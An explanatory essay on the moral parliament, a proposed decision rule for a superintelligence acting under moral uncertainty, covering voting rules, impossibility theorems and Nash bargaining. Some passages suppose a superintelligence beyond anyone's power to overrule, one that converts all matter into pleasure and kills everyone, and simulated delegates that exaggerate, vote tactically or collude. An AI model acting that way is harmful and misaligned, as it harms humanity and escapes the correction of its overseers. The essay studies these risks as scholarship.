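# Moral parliaments as the decision rule of a superintelligence

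## What is a moral parliament, and why consider one for a superintelligence?

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The decision-maker imagines an assembly in which every moral theory she finds at all plausible has delegates, with more delegates for the theories she thinks more probable. The delegates bargain and vote, and she acts on the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had the idea in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord. Bostrom first published it in a brief, informal blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009). He and Ord had individual people in mind, but others have since suggested a parliament as an AI's decision rule. The most demanding case is a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms human beings at practically every intellectual task.

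### Moral uncertainty

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still not know what she ought to do. Biologists might establish how much a pig suffers in a slaughterhouse, for example, without settling how much that suffering counts against the pleasure of eating pork. Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty. Catholic theologians wrote about it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) notes that philosophers otherwise gave it little serious attention until the end of the twentieth century.

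The modern discussion uses a few technical terms. A moral theory ranks the available options as morally better or worse. Utilitarianism, for example, ranks them by the total welfare they produce, while deontological theories rule out certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. A person's credence in a theory is the probability she assigns to its being correct. An option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a particular theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies these ideas to learning machines. It represents choiceworthiness as a number for each combination of a situation, an action the agent takes in it and the state that results. This number works much like the reward signal that such a machine learns to maximise, except that each theory has its own.

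Bostrom saw two obstacles to the obvious way of handling moral doubt, which is to multiply values by probabilities and add up, as one would with doubt about the weather. First, many moral theories deny that one should always maximise an expected value. Second, even theories that agree on maximising may measure different things. Suppose an action raises the total happiness in the world by 5 units and lowers average happiness by 2, as bringing a moderately happy new person into existence might. For someone with credence *p* in total utilitarianism and 1 − *p* in average utilitarianism, the action is right if 5*p* − 2*k*(1 − *p*) is positive, where *k* is the worth of one unit of average happiness in units of total happiness. At even credences, the action is right if *k* is below 2.5 and wrong if it is above, but neither theory gives a value for *k*.

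### The proposal of 2009

Bostrom's way around this was to let the theories' representatives negotiate. One assigns a probability to each of a set of mutually exclusive moral theories, and each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues, then vote, and one acts as the parliament decides. Bostrom added that the delegates should believe a lottery weighted by votes will settle the matter, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Nobody has to find *k*, because each delegate needs to know only how much the various issues matter according to her own theory.

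Bostrom illustrated the idea with a person who gives 10% credence to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism, the view that one ought to serve only one's own interests. If the delegates voted issue by issue, the egoists would win every time. With bargaining, the utilitarians could give up their small influence over most of the person's life in return for getting their way on the few matters most important to their theory. The person might then donate part of her income to research on existential risks, the dangers that could destroy humanity's future, and otherwise live for herself. Bostrom saw some wisdom in this, because a person who always followed her current favourite theory would be prone to what he called "dangerous and unstable extremism". The parliament allows unusual projects as long as they do not violate what the other major theories treat as central.

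He did not claim much more than that. He called the parliament "a kind of metaphor", probably not exactly correct and somewhat underdetermined. The underdetermination is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to build one, because a working parliament needs rules for who puts options on the agenda, how to count the votes and what happens if the delegates cannot agree.

### Kira's dinner

Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord formalized the proposal and applied it to a small example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. On Human Welfare, only human welfare matters. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs matter too, but clams count for almost nothing. On Animal Welfare, clams matter as well. No Pork is a deontological theory on which eating pork is always wrong.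 The first three views are forms of utilitarianism, so each permits only the dish that produces the most welfare as it counts welfare.

| Moral view | Kira's credence | What she may order |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

The simplest rule is to follow one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. For Kira that is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. A second rule is to choose one's favourite option, the one most likely to be permissible. Kira adds up her credences in the views that allow each dish. The pie gets 40%, the curry 30% (10 + 20) and the linguine 50% (30 + 20), so she orders the linguine.

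Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. If Human Welfare is true, Kira loses a little pleasure by choosing the wrong dish. If Animal Welfare is true, two of the dishes involve the mistreatment and slaughter of creatures that matter morally, and if No Pork is true, ordering the pie breaks an absolute prohibition. The weighted sum is designed to reflect such differences. To apply it, one multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds the products, and chooses the option with the highest total. This is called maximising expected choiceworthiness, and *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how credences in ethical theories should vary with the situation, describes it as the standard way of aggregating under moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord think Kira would plausibly order the lentil curry under this rule.

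They say "plausibly" because the table records only which dishes are permissible, not how much better one is than another. Let *d* be the extra pleasure Kira would get from the linguine over the curry, which counts in the linguine's favour on all three utilitarian views. Let *h* be the harm to the clams, which counts only on Animal Welfare, and suppose that No Pork is indifferent between the two dishes. The curry then has the higher weighted sum if 0.1*h* is greater than 0.8*d*, that is, if the harm to the clams is more than eight times as weighty as Kira's extra pleasure. Most people who think that clams matter at all would probably accept that for a whole plate of them, but the example doesn't include that judgement. To rule out the pork pie in the same way, Kira would also need a number for the breach of an absolute prohibition, on the same scale as her enjoyment of dinner, and philosophers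 have no agreed method for finding one.

The parliament's verdict is also a judgement. With round credences, Kira can imagine 100 delegates: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Sixty firmly oppose the pork pie. Only the 10 Animal Welfare delegates object strongly to the linguine, and nobody objects strongly to the curry, though many would prefer another dish. Newberry and Ord conclude that the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry as the dish everyone can accept.

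This is less certain than the corresponding result for the weighted sum. Between the linguine and the curry, the 70 delegates of Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare prefer the linguine, the 20 from No Pork have no reason to prefer either, and the 10 from Animal Welfare prefer the curry. The linguine would also beat the pork pie by 60 to 40. For the curry to win, the Animal Welfare delegates must persuade many others to give up a dish they like slightly better, and they have little to offer in exchange when only dinner is on the agenda. They would do better if the parliament were also deciding about next week's dinners or Kira's charitable giving. The outcome therefore depends on what the delegates can trade and how hard they bargain, which the example doesn't specify.

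### From one dinner to everything

If Kira orders badly, she can order something else tomorrow, and if her moral views are seriously mistaken, other people and the law limit the damage. Mistakes by a superintelligence that had gained a lasting advantage over everyone else would be much harder to correct. In his later work on which values to give such a system, Bostrom described the main danger as locking in mistaken moral views. No ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and every past age held moral beliefs that now look appalling. Basing a superintelligence's final goal on our present convictions would preserve their errors and end any chance of correcting them.

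Scale matters as well as permanence. A person decides one thing at a time, whereas a superintelligence might settle the use of every resource within reach in a single plan. A moral theory that seems merely eccentric in conversation can be lethal when applied at that scale. Bostrom's example was hedonistic consequentialism, which holds that an act is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that acted on this theory alone might convert all accessible matter into whatever generates pleasure most efficiently. This would kill everyone, because human brains are not the most efficient way to generate pleasure.

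However, the same scale means that a compromise can require very little sacrifice. Bostrom went on to imagine setting aside the Milky Way for humanity and using a hundred billion other galaxies to produce pleasure. This sacrifices about one part in a hundred billion by the hedonist's own standard, but by almost any other standard it is the difference between extinction and a future of billions of years. Bostrom said he would be inclined to prefer it. Delegates with different priorities would look for just this sort of deal, although Bostrom did not derive it from a parliament and his discussion of value selection centres on other proposals. It resembles the settlement between the egoist and the utilitarian in 2009, with galaxies in place of income.

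Nobody would be able to overrule the system, either. Voters can dismiss a human government, and a later parliament can repeal what an earlier one enacted. A moral parliament would put some of that opposition inside the decision-maker, where delegates would have to persuade or bargain with each other before the system acted. This is an imperfect substitute for outside control because the same system would imagine all the delegates, so if it misunderstood a theory, that theory's delegates would misunderstand it too. The parliament guards against excessive confidence in one moral theory, but not against a system that is incompetent at ethics or has no interest in following the procedure.

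Bostrom took seriously the option of letting a superintelligence work out which moral theory is true, because he thought it would be better placed than its makers to settle hard questions. But it would have to act while it was still working this out, and it might never reach certainty. Its makers also don't have to share a moral theory to agree on a parliament. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) takes two related arguments from a 2017 paper by Bogosian. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on a machine that has a single theory built in. The second is that where opinion divides widely among many theories, any one they build in is statistically unlikely to give the right decisions. Both arguments support building moral uncertainty into the machine, but they do not by themselves favour a parliament over the weighted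 sum, which Bogosian preferred.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made the most direct proposal for a parliament. In his automated moral parliament, an AI would simulate representatives who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and would then follow the outcome. Suppose people think there is a 40% chance that utilitarianism is correct, a 30% chance that Kantianism is, which is based on duty, and a 30% chance that virtue ethics is, which starts from good character. Each theory gets seats in those proportions. The utilitarians might want to replace human beings with digital minds that use resources better. The Kantians would never agree to killing people, but have no strong view on how happy people should be. Hendrycks imagines a deal in which humanity survives and the AI makes people's lives go as well as possible, which satisfies both delegations and leaves human beings better off than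 under either theory alone.

The deal works because the two delegations care most about different things. If the Kantians held that the AI should not manage human happiness at all, there would be much less to trade. Hendrycks says that a parliament does not guarantee a good result and recommends it as one safeguard among several. *Moral Uncertainty*, a page on the website of his AI safety textbook, lists three advantages over writing fixed values into a machine: the system could adapt as values change, it would favour compromises over fanatical options, and people could see how it reasons. Only the tendency to compromise comes from the bargaining itself. Someone would have to revise the credences for the system to adapt, and people could see how it reasons only if they could follow what the delegates say to each other, which is a lot to assume of a superintelligence.

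Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use "parliament" in a different sense, for a body of AIs with deliberately different outlooks that holds power but acts only when its members largely agree. They propose it because they worry that a capable AI might encounter a philosophical argument that overturns its values, in particular an argument that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth. As a toy example, they suggest tuning three copies of the language model GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. An experimenter would show them invented evidence that the badness of early death is an evolutionary illusion, then ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. A single no vote would block the killing.

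This design does not use credences, and Dale and Saad consider forbidding the members to make deals in case they collude. The design is meant to ensure that when the members go wrong, the result is inaction that someone can later correct. Dale and Saad accept that this loses its appeal where inaction is dangerous, as in combat or on a motorway. For a superintelligence in control of the future, doing nothing could be among its most consequential choices, so a rule of this kind would restrain its decisions but the superintelligence would still need some way to make them.

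### Seats for theories, seats for people

Hendrycks's textbook describes a parliament of "important moral views or stakeholders", but representing views and representing stakeholders are quite different. In Bostrom and Ord's parliament, the seats belong to moral theories, and a theory's share depends on how likely it is to be true. In the other kind, the seats belong to people or groups of people, and a view's share depends on how many people hold it. Suppose 90% of people believe that animals have no moral standing, and an AI, having weighed the arguments, gives this belief a credence of 20%. The belief would have 20 of 100 delegates in the first parliament and 90 in the second.

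Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, draws a distinction that helps show how giving seats to people differs from giving them to theories. When two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, their opinions are evidence about the truth. When they disagree about whether to ski or snorkel on holiday, there is no truth to find, and the sensible aim is a fair compromise. A moral disagreement could call for either approach, or for applying some moral principle and largely ignoring what each person thinks. Robinson finds all three approaches in the literature on AI, with little argument for choosing one over another, and proposes to frame the choice as a question of moral risk. Giving seats to people is a compromise in this sense. Giving seats to theories mixes the approaches. The credences are estimates of where the truth lies, and people's beliefs may be part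 of the evidence for them, but the delegates then bargain as though they were planning a holiday.

The two parliaments would differ most if a superintelligence made progress in ethics. As its credence in one theory approached certainty, that theory's delegates would come to hold nearly all the seats, and people who still disagreed would lose their representation. If the seats belonged to people instead, they would keep their representation however strong the arguments against them. Whether that is a merit depends on whether one fears moral error more than domination. However, animals and future generations could not hold seats in a parliament of people unless someone decided to appoint proxies. In a parliament of theories they would not need proxies, since the delegates of any theory on which they matter would bargain on their behalf.

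Some current work on AI uses delegates that represent people. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of individual users, each agent starting from its user's views. The platform's makers warn that such delegation can fail in ways nobody yet understands well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known proposal for a superintelligence, also starts from people. It would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer and had grown closer together. The AI would act where these idealised wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The proposal involves no parliament or bargaining, but it shares the gap just described. Bostrom worried that if only living humans counted at the start, an ungenerous minority among them could block protection for animals or digital minds.

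Giving seats to moral theories leaves open whose credences determine how many seats each theory gets. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* defines credence as the degree of belief of the agent "or the agent's designer". Which of them it is hardly matters in a laboratory experiment, but it matters a great deal for a superintelligence. A company that set the credences according to its own views would control the parliament without voting in it, while a system that set them for itself could reassign seats as its opinions changed. Hendrycks's example suggests a third arrangement, since his 40, 30 and 30% stand for what people think. The public would then decide how many delegates each theory gets, and the delegates would still represent the theories.

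## Which voting rule should the parliament use?

Once each theory has its delegates, the parliament needs a rule for turning their votes into an action. The same delegates, with the same convictions, can reach quite different decisions under different rules, which is why Newberry and Ord describe the moral parliament as a family of procedures.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities showed how much the voting rule can affect the outcome with its Moral Parliament Tool, which simulates dividing a charitable budget among projects. It designed one parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Utilitarians of various kinds held about two thirds of the seats. When the largest party decided alone, the money went to preventing global catastrophes. Under the weighted sum, it went to work on AI and shrimp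 welfare, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money more widely, and the spread was widest when each party controlled its own share of the budget, with or without bargaining.

### Rival methods as voting rules

Newberry and Ord point out that the methods Kira could have used at dinner are parliaments with unusual rules. If she follows her favourite theory, the party with the most delegates has absolute power, even with only 40 of the 100 seats. If she chooses her favourite option, she is using approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. The weighted sum corresponds to range voting, in which each delegate gives every option a score and the highest total wins.

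The rules about which scores delegates may give then determine how the parliament makes intertheoretic comparisons. One parliament might ask for honest scores on a common scale, so delegates who see enormous stakes can give enormous scores. Another might make every delegate give 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best.

The match is exact only if delegates under approval and range voting vote sincerely and make no deals. The weighted sum therefore differs from Bostrom's parliament less in the type of ballot than in whether delegates may make deals or vote strategically. Newberry and Ord accept that these parallels could suggest the parliament adds little, but they value the parallels because they let philosophers apply what political theorists know about elections.

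### One trial, four counts

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a judge, Julia, who is very confident that the defendant in a murder trial is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and kill several people. If she orders a retrial, the court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. Julia divides her credence among three theories.

| Moral theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
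|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

Approval voting requires a further assumption about what each delegate finds acceptable. For example, we might assume that the utilitarians accept only a conviction, the common-sense delegates accept either course that spares an innocent man, and the deontologists accept only an immediate acquittal. The Borda rule needs only the delegates' rankings. Each delegate gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, so the retrial earns 35 + (2 × 34) + 31 = 134 points.

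| Rule | Convict | Retrial | Acquit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | 35 | 34 | 31 | convict |
| Approval | 35 | 34 | 65 | acquit |
| Borda | 70 | 134 | 96 | retrial |
| Proportional chances, no deals | 35% | 34% | 31% | a lottery |

Under plurality voting, the judge, Julia, convicts a man she believes is innocent, although 65 delegates think this is the worst option. Under approval voting, she acquits him at once, although 69 delegates would prefer a retrial. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think a retrial is intuitively right, since Julia is certain that it is at least second best.

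The weighted sum could favor either the retrial or the conviction, depending on how large the stakes are for each theory. If each theory scores its best option 1, its middle option 0.5 and its worst 0, the retrial wins. If the stakes are *k* times as large for utilitarianism as for the other two theories, a conviction scores 35*k* and a retrial 17.5*k* + 49.5, so the conviction wins once *k* exceeds about 2.8. Julia would have to judge for herself whether several deaths in a riot weigh that much more than a wrongful conviction, because the rankings don't measure how much more one theory has at stake than another.

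### Theories that only rank

Some theories may only rank options. On Kant's view, for example, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord doubt that it makes sense to ask which of these two gaps is larger. They recommend the Borda rule for such theories, and the weighted sum for theories whose scores are comparable.

Voting theorists more often favour methods that elect any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. In Julia's parliament, the retrial beats the other options by 65 to 35 and 69 to 31. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject these methods because raising the credence in a theory, and so giving it more delegates, can lead to a result that the theory ranks lower. They imagine a military commander who has four ways of getting aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five moral theories.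 One head-to-head method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is to arm her soldiers heavily. She then hears new arguments for one theory and raises her credence in it from one sixteenth to a quarter. The method now picks the option of bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks below arming the soldiers.

Under any method that always elects a head-to-head winner when one exists, raising the credence in a moral theory can lead the parliament to choose an option that the theory ranks lower. A person who rarely changes her moral views might never notice this, but a superintelligence that kept studying ethics would revise its credences often. The Borda rule avoids the problem because the delegates a theory gains add the most points to the options they rank highest.

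Its weakness is that it can fail to favour a compromise. If half the delegates rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, all three get the same score. Many people would pick B as the safe middle course. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept the tie because they think favouring B would amount to a kind of risk aversion. The tie is awkward for a procedure whose main attraction is finding compromises. But B might be almost as good as each side's favourite or almost as bad as its worst option, and rankings don't show which.

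AI developers already use something close to the Borda rule. To train a language model on human feedback, they commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a score to each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this method ranks answers by their Borda scores. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that divide opinion, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, the method instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

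*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box". A team that trained a system to imitate a moral parliament would likewise be choosing a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. The trained system might also fail to follow that rule. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when a model must score all answers with one simple formula, it can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers.

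### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can do everything one might reasonably ask. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow's theorem is that it cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
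- No single voter always gets her way.

In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 online discussion that tried to formalise Bostrom and Ord's idea, one contributor advised deciding early which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Following one's favourite theory gives up non-dictatorship, because a single party decides everything. The weighted sum avoids Arrow's theorem by using scores as well as rankings, but those scores must be comparable across theories.

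The Borda rule does not meet the second condition. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a manager choosing between a single mother with no other prospects, a well-qualified graduate and a young man from a poor background. Thirty delegates rank them in that order, another 30 rank them graduate, young man, mother, and the remaining 40 rank them young man, mother, graduate. The young man wins with 110 points, against 100 for the mother and 90 for the graduate. But if the mother, who would have lost anyway, withdraws, the graduate beats the young man by 60 to 40. The majority preferences here also form a cycle, which causes further trouble over a series of decisions.

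*Accounting for Context* proves that a broad class of methods violates the condition about unanimous preferences when credences vary with the context, even though that condition looks the safest of the three. Suppose options A and B score 5 and 6 under one theory, and 1 and 2 under another. If an AI judged A mainly by the first theory and B mainly by the second, it would compare roughly 5 with roughly 2 and choose A, although B is better under both theories. A parliament can guard against this by fixing how many delegates each theory gets before the delegates start comparing options.

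Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, every voting rule that involves neither chance nor a dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misrepresenting her preferences. Under plurality, for example, the judge convicts if Julia's deontologists vote honestly for an acquittal, but a retrial wins with 65 votes if they vote for that instead.

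MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think tactical voting is not a problem for moral uncertainty, because the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options. Newberry and Ord suggest that one could just assume delegates don't vote tactically. Both answers work for imaginary delegates. But if a superintelligence ran its delegates as capable agents and relied on them to report what their theories recommend, they would have a reason to exaggerate. One contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion expected rational delegates to exaggerate when bargaining, and another proposed making them display their true preferences. This would stop them lying to each other, but they could still vote tactically.

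Adding chance to the voting rule partly solves the problem of dishonest voting. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) cites Gibbard's 1977 result that, among rules that produce lotteries, only the random dictator treats all voters alike, lets any option win and never rewards dishonesty. This rule draws one voter at random and chooses her favourite option. A voter's ballot matters only if she is drawn, so she has no reason to name anything but her favourite.

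However, the draw can ignore a strong consensus. Brandt and colleagues give an example in which three of five voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, a fourth ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, and the fifth ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. A majority ranks *a* first and nobody ranks it last, yet it wins only 60% of the time. Option *c* wins 20% of the time, even though four of the five voters rank it last.

Maximal lotteries, another randomised rule, avoid this particular failure. Suppose we draw one option from each of two lotteries and ask a random voter to choose between them. A lottery is maximal if, against any other lottery, its option is at least as likely to be chosen. If one option beats all the others head to head, it wins for certain, so Julia would order the retrial. In the hiring case, the graduate and the young man would each have a 40% chance and the mother 20%.

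Maximal lotteries also have some support from work on AI. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims at them. When developers see only anonymous comparisons, the method keeps the worst-case loss of average welfare about as small as any method can. The guarantee for the usual Borda-like training is at least twice as bad when people's choices closely track their preferences. However, the proof puts everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing the same for moral theories would mean assuming that their stakes are comparable.

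Voters can also manipulate maximal lotteries. Brandt and colleagues assume that voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome. They prove that, with four or more options, no rule can then be efficient, immune to manipulation, and even-handed between voters and between options. A more serious drawback for a moral parliament is that a party with 51 of the 100 seats would get its favourite option with certainty, however disastrous the other 49 delegates thought it was.

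### Proportional chances voting

Requiring unanimity would protect the 49, but the representatives might fail to find agreements that benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play the representatives of three groups with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group. In a separate study of unanimity with another model, the representatives reached mutually beneficial agreements in only 6 of 60 games. This rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan.

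Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting, which gives minorities influence but not a veto. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Without negotiation, this would amount to the random dictator rule. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because the winning vote may be for a compromise that reflects everyone's preferences and power.

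Under this rule a majority no longer has complete control. A party with 95 delegates has a 5% chance of losing to the other five, so it gains by offering them a compromise they would accept. In Julia's parliament, suppose a utilitarian delegate values the worst option at 0, the best at 1 and a retrial at *u*. Without a deal, the lottery is worth 0.35 + 0.34*u* to that delegate, who therefore prefers a certain retrial if *u* is above about 0.53. For a deontologist the threshold is about 0.47, and the common-sense delegates want a retrial anyway. If both thresholds are met, all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for a retrial. Under plurality, the common-sense delegates and deontologists could have outvoted the utilitarians without considering what they wanted.

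The drawback of actually holding the lottery is that it may pick an option that almost every delegate abhors. Over many small decisions, good and bad draws tend to even out, but a superintelligence that settled the whole future in a single plan would draw only once. A theory with 1% credence would then have a 1% chance of deciding everything if its delegates refused to compromise.

This is why Bostrom and Ord added the hidden plurality count, in which the delegates believe there will be a lottery but the option with the most votes wins. *Automated Parliaments*, a proposed design for AI systems, also has its delegates believe that proportional chances voting decides the result. Capable delegates might stop believing this, but the deception has interesting effects even if they don't.

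In one example, two parties with 70 and 30 delegates choose among three options. Option A is worth 10 to the larger party and 1 to the smaller, option B is worth 1 to the larger and 10 to the smaller, and a compromise is worth 6 to each. If all delegates vote for their favourite, the larger party expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and the smaller expects 3.7. If the parties instead agree that all 30 delegates of the smaller party and 30 of the larger will vote for the compromise, while the other 40 vote for A, the larger party expects 7.6 and the smaller 4. Both gain from the deal, and the compromise wins the real count by 60 to 40.

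If the delegates had known that plurality decides, the larger party could have imposed A. Taking the scores at face value, the weighted sum would also have chosen A, by 7.3 to 6. Newberry and Ord argue more generally that the weighted sum is poor at finding compromises. In this example, the compromise has the highest weighted sum only if each theory's weight, which combines its credence with the intertheoretic comparison, is between four ninths and five ninths. A compromise worth 5 to each party could not win with any weights.

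But the deal is bad for the larger party, which gets 6 after expecting 7.6 from the deal and 7.3 from refusing. If the negotiations had failed, A would have won by 70 to 30, and the smaller party would have had no chance of winning, rather than the 30% chance it believed it had. The hidden count therefore protects minorities only when a false belief leads others to make a deal with them.

### The vote-splitting objection

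A reader of Bostrom's 2009 post noticed that the same false belief can make an option win even though most delegates reject it. Suppose five theories have 16% credence each. Each theory's delegates favour a different option, A1 to A5, but they care little which of these wins and think it very important to avoid a sixth option, X. A sixth theory, with 20% credence, favours X. If every delegate votes for their favourite, X wins with 20 votes to 16 for each of the others, although the decision-maker is 80% sure that X is badly wrong.

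The five parties have no reason to unite against X, because they believe that a lottery will decide and that X has a 20% chance whatever they do. Suppose each party values its own favourite at 1, the other four parties' favourites at 0.98 and X at 0. If they vote separately, each expects 0.16 + (0.64 × 0.98), or about 0.787. If they all backed A1, its own party would expect 0.8, but the other four would expect only 0.784. If they drew lots to decide which option to back, each would again expect about 0.787. Under a real lottery, X would have a 20% chance of winning, and under an open plurality vote the five parties would unite and defeat it. X is certain to win only when the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes is chosen.

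Negotiation can sometimes prevent this. If someone proposed a sixth similar option that all five parties valued at 0.99, each party would expect 0.792 if all five backed it, and it would beat X by 80 to 20. The five parties would also concede a lot on other issues to remove what they think is a one-in-five chance of disaster, so X's delegates might trade their votes for those concessions. The objection is strongest when no shared option exists and X's supporters would not trade their votes for any concession.

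A contributor to *Polymath-style attack* suggested replacing plurality with approval voting. Each of the five options would then get 80 approvals and X only 20. But if the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning is proportional to its approvals, X's apparent chance falls from 20% to 20 in 420, or less than 5%. X's supporters would lose most of their bargaining power merely because their opponents had several similar options to approve. If there were only one such option, X's apparent chance would still be 20%.

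The same contributor thought the problem would disappear if the delegates voted on only two options at a time. Any of A1 to A5 would beat X by 80 to 20. But someone must then choose the pairs and their order, and Bostrom's model has no rule for that. Votes between two options also leave little room for compromise. Another participant imagined a single decision in which A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to a slightly more probable one. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so A wins the hidden count.

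A third suggestion was to eliminate options one at a time in rounds of voting. The delegates would forget each round and believe that every vote was the only one. When A5 drops out, its supporters turn to one of the other four, and X eventually loses. But a good compromise may drop out early because few delegates rank it first. Kira's lentil curry, the first choice of only the 10 Animal Welfare delegates and perhaps some of the 20 from No Pork, could easily be eliminated early unless the other delegates had already agreed to support it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject the ranked-ballot version of this method because ranking an option higher can make it lose. The designer would have to deceive the delegates about their own past as well as about the count.

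A smaller change would keep the supposed lottery but ask each delegate for a full ranking. Delegates would believe that only their first choices enter the draw, so the deals would work as before, and they would have no tactical reason to misreport the rest of their rankings. The decision-maker would secretly count the full rankings, either head to head or by the Borda rule. Under either method, the compromise would still win in the example with 70 and 30 delegates, and X would lose in the vote-splitting example.

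A head-to-head count could harm a theory when its credence rises, and a Borda count could let a losing option affect which of the others wins. The Borda count is probably better for a superintelligence whose moral views are still developing, because the designers can merge near-identical options before a vote but cannot know in advance which theories will gain credence.

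## Should the delegates bargain instead of voting?

Whichever voting rule a parliament uses, someone still has to work out what deals the delegates would make before they vote. Newberry and Ord could say only that Kira's delegates would plausibly settle on the lentil curry. Economists have formulas for predicting deals, and *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies the best-known one to moral theories. Its model has no vote. The formula calculates the deal from the credence in each theory, each theory's scores for the options, and the outcome if talks break down.

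### The Nash bargaining solution

The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash. Suppose there are two theories, with credences *p* and 1 − *p*. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point, the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. Leaving aside options that either side likes less than disagreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest value of

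(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*)

With more theories, the product has more factors. It is zero if any side gains nothing, so an option scores above zero only if every side gains something. The exponents give more weight to the more credible theories. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion explained the exponents by counting delegates. If each of 100 delegates contributes her gain as one factor, a theory with 70 delegates contributes its gain 70 times. For the same reason, two identical theories do equally well whether they bargain separately or as one.

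The formula needs no intertheoretic comparisons, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten raises every option's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let the decision-maker choose lotteries as well as definite options, so each theory must score a lottery as the average of the scores of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A theory that judges every gamble by its worst result fits neither this model nor the weighted sum.

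One of their examples has three options. The first is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, the third is the reverse, and the middle option is worth 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is worth 0 to both sides, the middle option's product is 0.7 whatever the credences. If the first delegation asks for a small chance *s* of getting its favourite instead, the scores become 0.7 + 0.3*s* and 0.7 − 0.7*s*. The second side loses 7/3 times what the first gains, so the change raises the product only if the first theory's credence is more than 7/3 times the second's, which means above 0.7. By symmetry, the middle option wins for all credences between 0.3 and 0.7. Beyond that range the bargain shifts gradually. When the first theory's credence is 0.8, its favourite gets a one-third chance and the middle option gets the other two thirds.

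### What happens if talks fail

When a union bargains with an employer, both know roughly what a strike would cost them. Imaginary delegates have no such fact to go on, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose for the results it gives. They consider three kinds:

- Each side gets the worst available outcome by its own lights, even if no single option is the worst for everyone.
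- A random dictator decides, so each theory's favourite option wins with a probability equal to its credence.
- The point comes from outside the negotiation. It might be doing nothing, or whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

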